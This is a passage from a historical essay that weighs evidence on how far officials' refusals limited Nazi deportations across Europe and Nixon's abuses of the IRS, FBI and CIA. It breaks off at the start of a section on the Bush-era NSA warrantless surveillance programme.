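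The earlier steps are harder to classify as unlawful. Officials dismissed Jews and seized their property under published statutes and decrees, which German courts enforced. The Allies avoided this problem in the Nuremberg charter by making crimes against humanity punishable "whether or not in violation of the domestic law" of the country concerned (quoted in Hilberg). Post-war courts, including German ones, found the killings criminal, but a tax clerk who refused to process a confiscation in 1941 would have been disobeying a valid German decree. Much of the work that made the killing possible therefore falls outside a narrow definition of unlawful orders.

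### The purge of 1933

By the time the deportations began, the regime had been removing likely opponents from public service for eight years. The Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, passed on 7 April 1933, let the government dismiss officials of Jewish descent, with exceptions such as front-line veterans, and anyone whose political record made their loyalty doubtful. Historians usually estimate that 1% to 2% of civil servants lost their jobs under the law, with higher losses among senior officials in Prussia.

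The officials who remained were mostly not committed Nazis. Nützenadel, in *Bureaucracy, Work and Violence*, an introduction to research on the Reich Labour Ministry, reports that the ministry dismissed its Jewish employees and many trade unionists, Social Democrats and Communists, and forced women out of leading positions. Yet its leadership hardly changed, and until 1938 well under 20% of its staff belonged to the Nazi Party. A small purge was evidently enough to secure compliance, perhaps because it removed the people most likely to object and showed the rest what might happen to them if they did.

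Schlegelberger's career shows how quickly the remaining officials could adapt. O'Byrne (2022), in *‘Self-Coordination’ and Its Origins*, describes a March 1933 cabinet meeting at which Hitler demanded the execution of Marinus van der Lubbe, who had set fire to the German parliament. The law allowed only prison for arson, so the interior minister proposed a retroactive death penalty. Schlegelberger, then the Justice Ministry's state secretary, protested that no civilised country punished people under a law that had not existed when they acted. By the end of the month, he had presented the cabinet with a bill for the retroactive penalty, and the state executed van der Lubbe in January 1934.

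O'Byrne attributes the reversal partly to the ministry's fear that rival bodies would take over its work if it proved unhelpful. The concession did not protect the ministry for long. A later justice minister, Otto Thierack, handed Himmler criminal jurisdiction over Jews, Poles, Russians and Roma, explaining that the courts could make only a small contribution to exterminating them.

### Obedience, ambition and belief

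The economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1986 against the view that officials were simply obeying, a view that would make the number who refused an order the important question. In their model, as summarised by Mixon, Sawyer and Treviño (2004), Nazi leaders let officials compete to offer solutions to the "Jewish question" and repaid useful initiatives with informal rewards, rather than relying on rigid commands to passive subordinates. The 2004 paper, *The bureaucracy of murder*, adds evidence that the most inventive or efficient subordinates did very well under this system.

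Much of the documentary record fits this model. The Foreign Office fought to keep its role in negotiating deportations with Germany's allies. Two SS officers, Rudolf Höss and Christian Wirth, quarrelled over which gas to use. Greiser reported progress on the murder of 100,000 Jews and, in the same letter, asked permission to use the same unit to kill Poles with tuberculosis. Nobody had ordered him to do this, and he was disappointed when permission never came.

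Refusal can do little to stop a system that relies on officials to volunteer. An official who does not volunteer has disobeyed nobody, and the leader hears from a more eager colleague instead. Milgram's participants hardly ever gave the maximum shock when they could choose the level, but they had nothing to gain by it. German officials could gain promotion, influence and apartments that had belonged to Jews by volunteering.

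In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Goldhagen argued that the killers acted from conviction. He began with Captain Wolfgang Hoffmann of Battalion 101, who refused in writing to have his men sign a promise not to steal because he found the demand insulting. Hoffmann clearly did not believe that every refusal was dangerous, and his superiors tolerated this one. His refusal is good evidence that fear did not keep such men killing, but weaker evidence that hatred did, because a man may also shoot to avoid looking weak in front of his friends.

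Browning gave more weight to the situation. *Ordinary Organizations*, a later study of the battalion by the sociologist Stefan Kühl, lists the conditions Browning thought necessary, including the brutality of war, racism, careerism, deference to authority, and the division of killing into routine tasks. In an extract from his book *Ordinary Men* in The Montreal Review, Browning writes that distance from the victims, more than frenzy, was one of the keys to the policemen's behavior.

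O'Byrne doubts that belief fully explains the conduct of civil servants in Berlin, because many of them had served the Kaiser and then a democracy with similar readiness. Still, being willing to serve a new government is very different from being willing to deport its citizens. Franz Rademacher, who ran the Foreign Office's Jewish desk, said after the war that he had only done his duty. He had reason to say so because, as Grobman notes, German courts were more lenient towards defendants who had acted from duty than towards those who had acted from hatred.

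For the men near the top, obedience seems the weakest of these explanations. According to the historian Hans Mommsen, who puts more weight on bureaucratic mechanisms than on ideology, Himmler tried to halt the killing late in 1944 and Eichmann continued it. Eichmann's refusal made the outcome worse. Lower down, among people who scheduled trains or guarded streets, obedience and habit probably explain more. The three motives reinforced one another, because ambitious men found it convenient to believe in what their superiors wanted.

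### A dictatorship at war

The German case is extreme. By 1941 the regime had abolished rival parties, taken control of the press and spent eight years teaching the public to despise the victims. An official who objected could not turn to a legislature, and no court would back him against Hitler. If Ingber is right that officials' resistance depends on other institutions, refusals in such a state should fail, and Kreyssig's did. His defeat does not show that a judge's order would be as ineffective in a working democracy.

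Most of the people who complied would have risked an awkward conversation, a reprimand or a missed promotion by refusing, not death. Officials everywhere face those risks. If such mild penalties were enough to make people help with mass murder, they would presumably be enough to make officials help with an illegal audit, though officials might be less willing to act against people they regard as their own kind.

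Hilberg did not think German bureaucrats differed in moral character from other Germans. He wrote, in a passage Grobman quotes, that when everyone involved faced the test, there were "few lingerers and almost no deserters". He believed that if a population had truly opposed the killing, its officials would have obstructed it. He pointed to Fascist Italy, where generals, consuls, prefects and police inspectors repeatedly refused to help with deportations.

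## Statistical comparisons of official cooperation with deportation across Europe

Stories about individual officials cannot test Hilberg's remark about Italy. If a prefect refused to help with deportations and the Jews in his province survived, they might have survived anyway. A better test compares places where officials behaved differently but the Germans' demands, the terrain and the neighbours were similar. Nearby towns are more alike in these ways than whole countries are, so comparisons between them deserve more weight.

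### Towns on either side of an old border

The most careful comparison is within Germany. Prussia, the kingdom that unified Germany in 1871, had built more capable local governments than most other German states. In *The Cost of State-Building*, Heldring (2025) compared 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of Prussia's old border. Shortly before the deportations, towns on the two sides had similar Jewish populations and similar Nazi vote shares. A sudden difference in deportations at the border therefore probably reflects Prussia's legacy in local government.

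Heldring found that formerly Prussian municipalities deported about 37% more people than the others, after adjusting for the number of Jews in each place in 1939. The 37% figure is an approximation from a logarithmic scale. The predicted numbers were 126 people on the Prussian side and 88 on the other, a difference of 43%. The result hardly changed when he accounted for local Gestapo offices.

Heldring then matched the dates of individual deportations to 425 train transports. When a transport came, Prussian municipalities deported about 30% more people than the others. He also compared stops made by the same train, so that its size, crew and route could not explain the difference. In that comparison, Prussian municipalities deported 74% more people, after adjusting for how many Jews still lived in each place. Berlin inflates that figure, and the gap without Berlin is close to the earlier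 estimates.

Local officials could affect deportation numbers because the Gestapo used their records, buildings and vehicles. In Leipzig in January 1942, the mayor called together the heads of the police, finance and labour offices to prepare for a transport. The city provided a school gymnasium as an assembly point and made its trams available. Officials then went through the Gestapo's list, adding names they thought were missing and removing people they believed had died. Historians disagree about how much such help mattered, and some attribute the deportations almost entirely to the Gestapo. Heldring measured results rather than the clerks' work itself, so his evidence of their contribution is indirect.

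### Capacity and willingness

The municipalities that deported more people also provided better public services. They collected more tax per head, supported more of their unemployed, and did better at building roads and collecting rubbish. They were less likely to send in out-of-date statistics, and their staff had more specialised jobs. Most of these advantages were about the same before and after the Nazis took power. But Heldring found no difference in the 744 recorded attacks on Jews between 1930 and 1933, most of which party thugs committed without help from local government.

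These results suggest that the Prussian towns deported more people because they were better at administration, not because they hated Jews more. Towns with fewer deportations may have kept worse address lists, which would be what Ingber calls "neutral friction" rather than refusal.

Willingness probably mattered as well. The Prussian effect was concentrated in municipalities where the Nazi vote had been high, the regional party leader had pursued deportations early, and more of the office staff were tenured civil servants. Individual officials could also use their position to help. Friedrich Lehmann, who ran Frankfurt's finance department, got Jews taken off transports and hid a Jewish woman in his house.

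Many economists have expected strong bureaucracies to restrain politicians, partly because professional officials would be slow to carry out illegal orders. Heldring's findings are evidence against this only where the orders are legal, because the Nazis legalised each measure within Germany before carrying it out. He leaves open what officials would have done if the orders had been illegal. An earlier version of the paper, *Bureaucracy as a Tool for Politicians* (2023), appeared to give the economists' view some support, reporting less anti-Jewish violence in Prussian areas while German democracy still protected Jews. The 2025 version finds no such difference.

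### Brussels and Antwerp

Officials in occupied Belgium had firmer legal grounds for refusing. The Hague Convention of 1907 requires an occupying army to respect the country's laws unless absolutely prevented, and to respect the inhabitants' lives and religious convictions. Van Goethem's *La convention de La Haye, la collaboration administrative en Belgique* (2006) found that the Germans were strongly inclined to accept refusals based on the convention or on Belgian law. In July 1941 the German military commander, Alexander von Falkenhausen, expressly recognised that Belgian police could refuse to take part in arrests.

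In 1942 the mayors of the Brussels area refused to distribute the yellow stars that Jews had to wear, saying that this was not their task. They also refused to help with round-ups, according to the Canon van Vlaanderen, a history of Flanders. Antwerp's police, however, helped the Germans seize about 1,000 people on 15 August. A second raid, on 27 August, failed because some policemen had warned Jews in return for gifts. The Germans then threatened to imprison the police unless they arrested 1,000 Jews the next day, and the police handed over about 1,150. In September, without such a threat, policemen joined another raid that caught 1,422.

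The few Antwerp policemen who refused were punished lightly. The Brussels Times' *The Year of Silence* reports that the mayor, Leo Delwaide, took away a few days of their holiday and put a remark in their files.

The Germans deported 65% of the registered Jews in Antwerp but 37% in Brussels, according to *Logiques administratives et persécution anti-juive* (Majerus 2003). Police conduct may not explain the whole gap of 28 percentage points, because Van Goethem lists several other differences between the cities. The Germans carried out four raids in Antwerp and one in Brussels, and the first Antwerp raids took people by surprise. Antwerp's Jews lived closer together, and antisemitism was stronger there. One Catholic priest in eight helped Jews in Antwerp, compared with one in two in Brussels. The three successful raids involving Antwerp police caught about 3,600 people, some of whom the Germans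 would have found without police help.

The mayors' refusal did not stop either measure. The Germans arranged for others to distribute the stars in Brussels and raided the city themselves in September 1942. They may have caught fewer people because they had fewer men who knew the streets, but the city totals are not enough to work out how many fewer.

Brussels officials had also complied with earlier orders. In October 1940, Belgium's senior civil servants, who were running the ministries while the government was in exile, refused to take part in discrimination against Jews, citing the constitution and the Hague Convention. The Germans issued the anti-Jewish ordinances themselves that month, and Majerus shows that all the Brussels municipalities applied them, including one that required municipalities to dismiss Jewish employees.

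### Dutch mayors and policemen

The Netherlands allows a comparison of many more towns. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes estimated how many Jews survived in each municipality by checking wartime registration lists against a book of the dead (Croes 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*). About 27% of the country's 140,000 Jews survived, but the share varied from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland.

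Croes and Tammes compared Jewish survival rates across the 47 Dutch municipalities with at least 100 Jewish inhabitants. The Germans had replaced many Dutch mayors with sympathisers, yet survival rates were not significantly lower in towns with pro-German mayors. Perhaps the mayors who stayed in office cooperated just as fully, or perhaps no mayor had much influence by then. Either way, the finding gives little support to officials who said they stayed to prevent something worse.

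The more pro-German policemen a town had, the fewer of its Jews survived. Croes and Tammes counted a policeman as pro-German if the authorities dismissed him after the war for his conduct. This measure could exaggerate the link, because investigators may have dismissed more policemen in towns where more Jews had died.

Other evidence suggests that police conduct affected how many Jews survived. In the province of Utrecht, loosely supervised Dutch detectives did most of the hunting for Jews in hiding, and they let many go, sometimes for money. About half of the province's Jews survived. In Limburg, where the survival rate was similar, the police had virtually stopped hunting Jews by 1943 under pressure from their neighbours, according to JTA's *In eye of Nazi storm Dutch Jews found unlikely refuge* (2014). In Amsterdam, by contrast, Dutch police arrested about 6,000 Jews, and 54 Dutch bounty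 hunters caught about 8,370 more.

The role of Dutch record-keepers is harder to measure. Croes doubts that the nearly complete register of Jews explains the low survival rate, because officials compiled it in the same way everywhere while survival varied. The register therefore cannot explain the differences between towns, but it could still have raised the death toll in all of them. Hürter and Zarusky (2008), in *Besatzung, Kollaboration, Holocaust*, summarise research by Christoph Kreutzmüller, who holds the unusually zealous Dutch registry officials partly responsible for the number of deaths.

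### Differences between countries

In *Swords or Shields?* (2011), the political scientist Ethan Hollander compiled figures for all the countries under German influence. He counted everyone deported or killed, including deportees who later came home, and used a broad definition of who was Jewish. His percentages therefore differ from death rates based on narrower definitions, such as the 73% implied by Croes's figure for the Netherlands.

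| Country | Deported or killed | What officials did | Who or what else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 67% | Registered Jews thoroughly; many police made arrests | A German civilian administration with a strong SS presence |
| Belgium | 53% | Registered Jews; police help varied by city | A German military administration; Jewish and Belgian resistance networks |
| France | 26% | Police arrested mainly foreign Jews at first | A French government that bargained over its citizens; protests by bishops |
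| Bulgaria | 18% | Deported Jews from occupied territory | Politicians, clergy and the king |
| Denmark | 6% | Police did not join the round-up | A German official's leak; neighbours with boats; Sweden |

Researchers disagree about the main cause of these differences. Fein (1979), in *Accounting for Genocide*, emphasised prewar antisemitism and the extent of SS control over each state by 1941. Hollander objects that the Netherlands was among the least antisemitic countries in Europe but lost a larger share of its Jews than Romania, which was far more hostile to them. Croes and Tammes also found no link between a town's vote for the Dutch Nazi party and the survival rate of its Jews.

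Hollander instead emphasises the type of occupation. Where Germany ruled through local leaders, it needed their help with the war and could not press them too hard to deport Jews. France's collaborating government, for example, let its police round up foreign Jews but was more reluctant to hand over Jewish citizens. His best evidence is Hungary, where about 8% of Jews had been victims before March 1944, while the country was Germany's loyal ally. Germany then occupied Hungary, and the total rose to 83% before the war ended.

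That contrast is weak evidence that officials acted as a check. Hungarian gendarmes and civil servants carried out most of the round-ups in 1944, so largely the same administration spared or deported people depending on who gave the orders. Indirect rule did not guarantee protection either, since Slovakia had its own government and still lost 80% of its Jews.

Geography partly explains why escape was easier from some countries. Denmark's Jews lived a short boat trip from neutral Sweden, whereas the Netherlands had few forests and lay between Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. But between 200,000 and 300,000 Dutch men later hid from forced labour, so the landscape did not make hiding impossible. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Dutch Jews tried to hide and at least 12,000 were caught. In Belgium, about 30,000 hid and at most 8,240 were caught. Hunting by the German security police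 and their local helpers probably explains part of that difference.

Hollander found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship across countries between later deportations and fewer deaths, even though a later start gave potential victims and helpers more time to prepare. Hungary's Jews died in huge numbers although deportations there began late. Within the Netherlands, Croes and Tammes found that survival was lower where deportations began later, and they could not readily explain why.

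### Denmark and Bulgaria

Denmark's government stayed in office until August 1943, and Germany deported no Jews from the country before then. In late September, Georg Duckwitz, a shipping expert at the German legation, told Danish politicians that a round-up was coming, and they warned the Jewish community. Neighbours, doctors and clergy hid Jews, and fishermen took more than 7,000 people to Sweden, which had offered them refuge. The Germans deported fewer than 500 Jews.

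Danish officials helped, but they did not start the rescue. The police stayed out of the round-up, and many coastguards ignored the boats. The senior civil servants then running the ministries protested, though they also discussed having the Danish authorities intern the Jews in Denmark to prevent their deportation. Without the leak, German police would probably have found most families at home, whatever the Danish police did.

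Bulgaria is an even clearer case because the same administration was involved in both outcomes. In February 1943 its commissioner for Jewish affairs agreed with a German envoy to deport 20,000 Jews. Bulgarian police and soldiers rounded up about 11,400 in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria occupied, and almost all of them died. Officials had also prepared to deport Jews from Bulgaria proper and had begun arrests in some towns.

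People from Kyustendil alerted Dimitar Peshev, deputy speaker of parliament. He and several colleagues confronted the interior minister, who suspended the deportations from Bulgaria proper. More than 40 members of the governing majority then signed Peshev's letter of protest, and leaders of the Orthodox Church also objected. King Boris later expelled Sofia's Jews to the provinces and kept Jewish men in forced labour, but he did not hand them over. Nearly 50,000 people survived because politicians withdrew an order that the administration was ready to carry out.

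### How much officials can be credited with

Refusal by administrators did not by itself stop the deportations in any of the five countries in the table. Danish police made a rescue easier after others had begun it, and Bulgarian officials mostly complied until ministers told them to stop. The French government's reluctance saved more people than any refusal by its civil servants, though Hollander attributes that reluctance largely to nationalism and political caution.

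The evidence for an effect is strongest for the police, who could decide at the door whether to make an arrest. Comparisons of Dutch towns, and of Brussels with Antwerp, suggest that more Jews survived where fewer policemen helped, but neither can show how many lives this saved. Heldring's estimate is more precise, but it measures how much competent help increased deportations, and he did not count refusals.

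## Officials who refused Nixon, and those who complied

Individual refusals are better documented for Richard Nixon's presidency, from 1969 to 1974, than for wartime Europe. A hidden system taped about 3,700 hours of his conversations from February 1971 to July 1973, so historians can often hear how he reacted when an official refused him. Congress also investigated many of his demands soon afterwards, while most of the people involved could still testify.

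*Too Many Nice Guys* (Koncewicz, 2014), a history dissertation that became the book *They Said No to Nixon* (2018), makes the fullest case that officials restrained Nixon. Koncewicz argues that Nixon never got a government that would readily punish his enemies only because some moderate Republicans in his administration said no.

### Tax audits

Randolph Thrower, a Republican lawyer from Georgia, was Nixon's first commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In March 1970, White House aide Clark Mollenhoff asked him to audit 13 people on a list from H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff. Thrower refused because he had too little information to justify any of the audits. They apparently never took place, so this case counts as stopped.

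Later that year the White House wanted to give a senior enforcement post at the agency to John Caulfield, a former New York detective who carried out political investigations for Nixon's staff. Thrower threatened to resign, and the White House dropped the idea, according to his affidavit in the House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), the evidence it compiled for Nixon's impeachment. Appointing Caulfield would probably have been lawful, so the episode mainly shows that a threat to resign could work. In January 1971, Thrower asked to see Nixon to warn him against bringing politics into tax collection. Nixon refused, and Thrower resigned.

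A commissioner could refuse to open an audit, but aides who only wanted information could get it from many other people in the agency. Time's *More Evidence* reports that aides often got it from an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree. Caulfield testified that Acree gave him audit details on the evangelist Billy Graham, the actor John Wayne and eight other entertainers.

Thrower's successor, Johnnie Walters, gave in the first time he faced serious pressure. In the summer of 1972 John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic adviser, demanded an investigation of Larry O'Brien, chairman of the Democratic National Committee, whom he suspected of hiding income from the businessman Howard Hughes. The IRS reported twice that O'Brien had declared the money. Walters wanted to wait until after the November election to interview O'Brien, but his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, told him to go ahead,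 and agents questioned O'Brien on 17 August.

In a recorded call on 29 August, Ehrlichman accused Walters of foot-dragging, and Walters told Shultz he was willing to give up his job. Walters later admitted to prosecutors that the agency "did fold to the pressure" by bringing the interview forward. His reluctance had almost no effect, and the inquiry ended because the agents had found nothing to use against O'Brien.

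### The list in the safe

On 11 September 1972 the White House counsel, John Dean, handed Walters lists of Democratic donors and people working for George McGovern, Nixon's opponent in the coming election. Dean asked for audits that would "not cause ripples". The Herald, an Indiana newspaper, later put the number of names at 575. Walters warned Dean that the audits would make the Watergate burglary, then a minor scandal, look like a "Sunday School picnic". Two days later Shultz glanced at the lists and told Walters to do nothing. Walters locked them in his safe and gave them to congressional investigators in 1973.

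The tapes show that Nixon learned of the refusal. When Dean told him on 15 September that Shultz might complain, Nixon said he would throw Shultz out of the office and that Walters was finished after the election. Yet he never raised the matter with Shultz. According to Tax Notes, the list never led to the harassment its compilers had intended.

Nixon's demand for discriminatory tax audits is the best example in his record of an order that was stopped. In July 1974 the House Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment that accused him of seeking these audits in violation of citizens' constitutional rights.

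Walters left in April 1973. Nixon had wanted to replace him with George Webster, a lawyer who had assured Ehrlichman he would act whenever the White House saw something it disliked. But Shultz opposed Webster, Webster's own tax violations then came to light, and the growing Watergate scandal ended Nixon's plans for the agency, so the refusal was never reversed.

Shultz also backed three officials at the budget office who refused to cut federal research money for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where students had protested against the Vietnam War. Kenneth Dam, William Morrill and Paul O'Neill saw no legal basis for the cuts and said they would rather resign. Caspar Weinberger, the new budget director, later took some steps towards the cuts, but nobody fully carried out the plan. The order is best coded as stopped, though no court ruled it unlawful.

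### Hoover and the Huston plan

In June 1970 Nixon asked the heads of four intelligence agencies how to collect more information on radical protesters. His aide Tom Charles Huston turned their options into a plan to open mail, burgle homes, tap more telephones and recruit more informants on campuses. Nixon approved it on 14 July, though the options paper had warned him that opening mail was illegal.

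J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, objected to the plan. He had authorised burglaries and mail opening for years before cutting them back in the 1960s. His deputy William Sullivan remembered him saying that "we are apt to get caught", and that he would carry out such operations if someone above him took responsibility. Sullivan had helped to design the plan and later fell out with Hoover, so he was not a neutral witness. But Hoover also offered, in his own memorandum to the attorney general, John Mitchell, to implement the plan at Mitchell's direction. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, quotes both in its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

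Hoover's rivalry with other agencies also gave him reason to object. He had broken off formal contact with the CIA that spring in a dispute over a source, and the plan would have created a permanent committee in which other agencies could outvote him. Mitchell, angry that the White House had bypassed him, took Hoover's objections to Nixon on 27 July and warned that the risk of exposure outweighed the benefits. Nixon withdrew the plan that day.

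The refusal narrowed the surveillance but did not stop it. The CIA went on opening mail, as it had since 1953. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, added more Americans to its watch list. The FBI lowered the minimum age for campus informants from 21 to 18, and in December the White House got a permanent intelligence committee after all. In 1971 Nixon's aides formed their own unit, the "Plumbers", partly because they no longer trusted the FBI to do such work. The Plumbers burgled the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

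Huston could not recall anyone in the working group objecting that the options were illegal. An Air Force colonel dropped out after the first meeting, and the Army's representative wanted nothing to do with domestic spying. But the Army was already preparing for Senate hearings on its surveillance of civilians, and the representative later said it would have resisted less without that scrutiny.

### The CIA and the Watergate investigation

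On 17 June 1972, police arrested five burglars at the Democratic National Committee's offices in the Watergate complex. The historian Garrett Graff argues in the National Constitution Center's *The Constitutional Legacy of Watergate* that Nixon could not let investigators pursue the break-in without exposing many earlier abuses. The Conversation's *Today's GOP leaders have little in common with those who resisted Nixon* recounts how he and Haldeman discussed stopping the investigation on 23 June, in a conversation recorded on what became known as the "smoking gun" tape. They decided to have the CIA warn the FBI that its inquiry might expose secret operations.

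The CIA's leaders complied at first. That afternoon Haldeman and Ehrlichman gave the instruction to the director, Richard Helms, and his deputy, General Vernon Walters (no relation to the tax commissioner). Helms said the agency had no connection with the burglary, but Walters went to the FBI's acting director, Patrick Gray, and warned him against pursuing leads in Mexico. Gray postponed interviews with two men whose cheques could link the burglars to Nixon's campaign. On 28 June Helms was still writing that the FBI should confine itself to people who had been arrested or were directly under suspicion.

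FBI investigators pressed Gray to continue, and on 5 July he demanded a written request from the CIA if it wanted the interviews stopped. Walters would not provide one. The next day he told Gray in a memorandum that the agency had no grounds to object, and Gray ordered the interviews. The CIA had slowed part of the investigation for 13 days, and the obstruction might have lasted much longer if the agency had not refused to continue.

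Walters was firmer when Dean asked the CIA to pay the burglars' bail and salaries. He replied that this would implicate the agency, which would have to report the payments to Congress. Nixon's personal lawyer, Herbert Kalmbach, then raised money for the burglars from private sources, so the scheme went ahead without the CIA.

Helms and Walters both later published memoirs that stressed their resistance. The 13 days and Helms's memorandum of 28 June show that the two men resisted less than the memoirs imply. Both had good reason to protect the CIA from a scandal it had not caused, whatever they thought about obstruction of justice.

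### The Saturday Night Massacre

By the spring of 1973 the Watergate cover-up was failing. Nixon nominated Elliot Richardson, a moderate Republican, as attorney general, and senators insisted that he appoint an independent prosecutor. Richardson chose Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor, and issued a regulation that allowed Cox to be removed only for "extraordinary improprieties".

In July a former aide revealed the taping system to Senate investigators. Cox demanded nine recordings. Trial judge John Sirica ordered Nixon to produce them, and an appeals court upheld the order on 12 October. Nixon instead offered summaries, to be checked against the tapes by a friendly senator, if Cox agreed to ask for no more. Cox rejected the offer and defended his decision at a televised press conference on Saturday 20 October.

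Nixon ordered Attorney General Elliot Richardson to dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, and Cox had done nothing improper, so Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, had made a similar commitment and also refused. The White House announced that it had fired Ruckelshaus.

The order then passed to Robert Bork, the solicitor general. Bork had made no promise to the Senate and believed the president was entitled to remove Cox. He considered dismissing Cox and then resigning, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay because no one was clearly in line to lead the department after him. That evening he signed the letter dismissing Cox. The White House announced the abolition of Cox's office, and FBI agents sealed it.

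The two refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours, so the main outcome is coded as "carried out by others". On 14 November Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled the dismissal illegal because it violated Richardson's regulation. An appeals court later vacated the ruling because the case had become moot.

Nixon had wanted to keep the tapes and regain control of the investigation. He failed at both because the court order still bound him after Cox's removal, Bork kept Cox's staff at work, and the public was furious. Telegrams reached Washington in record numbers, newspapers called for Nixon's resignation, and House members introduced impeachment resolutions. On 23 October, Nixon's lawyer told Sirica that the president would hand over the tapes.

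On 1 November Bork appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who was better protected than Cox had been because Nixon could not dismiss him without the support of a group of congressional leaders. Jaworski demanded 64 more recordings, and in July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to surrender them. They included the conversation of 23 June 1972, whose transcript Nixon released on 5 August. He announced his resignation three days later.

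Richardson and Ruckelshaus contributed mainly by making the dismissal a scandal. If Richardson had signed the letter firing Cox, the court order would still have stood, but the public would have seen a routine dispute between a president and a prosecutor instead of two senior Republicans giving up their jobs. But Cox's press conference had already alerted the country, so nobody can say how much of the outcry their departures caused.

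### What officials did without refusing

The tax agency helped Nixon on a far larger scale than it resisted him. In 1969, under Thrower, it set up the secret Special Service Staff to examine the taxes of activists and their organisations. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the agency "readily acceded" to pressure from Congress and the White House. The targets included the Ford Foundation and 50 branches of the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation. The unit chose many of them from FBI lists, without specific evidence that they had broken tax law. Donald Alexander, who followed Walters as commissioner, abolished the unit in 1973 after learning it existed.

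The Church Committee also documented domestic surveillance by other agencies, much of it illegal.

| Programme | Years | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters |
| FBI operations to disrupt political groups (COINTELPRO) | 1956–1971 | About 2,370 approved actions |
| CIA files on domestic dissent (Operation CHAOS) | 1967–1973 | Separate files on about 7,200 Americans |
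| NSA watch list | 1967–1973 | About 1,650 Americans |
| Tax agency's Special Service Staff | 1969–1973 | 8,000 individuals and 3,000 groups |

These figures do not measure obedience to Nixon alone, because most of the programmes began under earlier presidents. The CIA hid its mail opening from him and continued it after he withdrew the Huston plan, so its officers were ignoring a presidential decision in order to keep breaking the law. The figures also do not count the clerks and agents who quietly declined to take part. But Sullivan testified that in ten years on the government's main intelligence board he never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether an operation was lawful.

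In July 1971 officials complied with a much smaller request after some reluctance. Nixon was angry about how the Bureau of Labor Statistics had presented unemployment figures, and he suspected a Jewish conspiracy there. Haldeman had Fred Malek, a White House personnel official, count the Jews among the bureau's senior staff. Malek reported that 13 of 35 fitted the "demographic criterion". Within two months the Labor Department had moved two Jewish officials to less important posts.

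Malek later said he had resisted the request before giving in, and that he had no part in the transfers. His resistance evidently had no effect. No court ruled on the matter, but an executive order Nixon signed in 1969 prohibited religious discrimination in federal employment.

### How strong a barrier?

Koncewicz is right that appointees sometimes stopped Nixon. Shultz and Johnnie Walters could both have lost their jobs for ignoring the 1972 list, and the evidence does not depend on their memoirs, because the tapes record Nixon's fury at both men. The tapes also record Walters telling Ehrlichman, in the argument over O'Brien, that he was doing everything he could "to protect the President". Officials were probably more persuasive when they warned a superior about embarrassment than when they accused him of breaking the law, so such arguments reveal little about their private motives.

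However, Koncewicz chose cases in which someone had refused, and the same officials look less formidable when their compliance is counted too. Thrower turned down 13 audits while his agency, the IRS, was building files on thousands of activists. Shultz blocked the 1972 list a few weeks after pushing the O'Brien inquiry forward. Congress's Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation investigated White House pressure on the IRS. According to The Herald, the committee's chief of staff was less reassured by the agency's response to requests to go easy on seven of Nixon's friends.

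Some conservatives deny that Nixon was unusually dangerous. Pinkoski's *The Real Watergate Scandal* (2025) treats the standard account as a myth. Nixon did have precedents. In 1961, under President Kennedy, the tax agency began auditing right-wing groups that Kennedy had criticised, and it planned to investigate 10,000 tax-exempt organisations. This history makes it harder to credit a firm tradition of refusal at the agency for Nixon's failures, though it does not excuse him.

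Nixon's behaviour made refusal easier. He raged about Shultz in private but was polite to him in person, and left his aides to deliver the demands. Some aides also stalled. Dean recalled "a lot of dodging and ducking" over an order to break into the Brookings Institution, a think tank. A president willing to give Shultz a direct order and dismiss him the same day would have tested him much harder.

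Congress had also made the tax agency hard for a president to control. A 1952 reform had removed all but one of its political posts, and Dean complained that he could not place Nixon's supporters there. The reform had also made the agency's district offices more independent, and the Church Committee found that they would probably have resisted political targeting. The agency's national office created the Special Service Staff partly to bypass them.

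Courts, Congress and the press mattered in most of the other cases too. Hoover feared publicity, Vernon Walters did not want to explain payments to Congress, and Richardson was keeping a promise that senators had extracted from him. This fits Ingber's view that officials get their strength from other institutions. The 1972 list fits less well, because no judge, legislator or reporter knew about the request when Shultz and Johnnie Walters refused it. They only had to do nothing for the eight weeks until the election.

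## Refusals inside the US executive branch from 2004 to January 2021

In 1973, Elliot Richardson and William Ruckelshaus refused to dismiss Archibald Cox and left office one after the other, and Nixon needed only a third official to sign the dismissal letter. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials let George W. Bush know that they would resign together, and he then gave up part of a secret surveillance programme. In January 2021, senior officials in the department gave Donald Trump the same warning, and he then gave up a plan to have the department cast doubt on the election he had lost.

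### A secret programme with an expiry date

In October 2001, after the 11 September attacks, Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international calls and emails without a court order when it believed that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. The agency also collected metadata in bulk, which showed who had contacted whom but not what they said. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally required a special court's prior approval for such surveillance inside the United States.

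The internal watchdogs of the Justice Department and four defence and intelligence bodies later investigated this "President's Surveillance Program" (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). Bush renewed it every 30 to 60 days. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified its "form and legality" each time, so the Justice Department had a regular chance to object.

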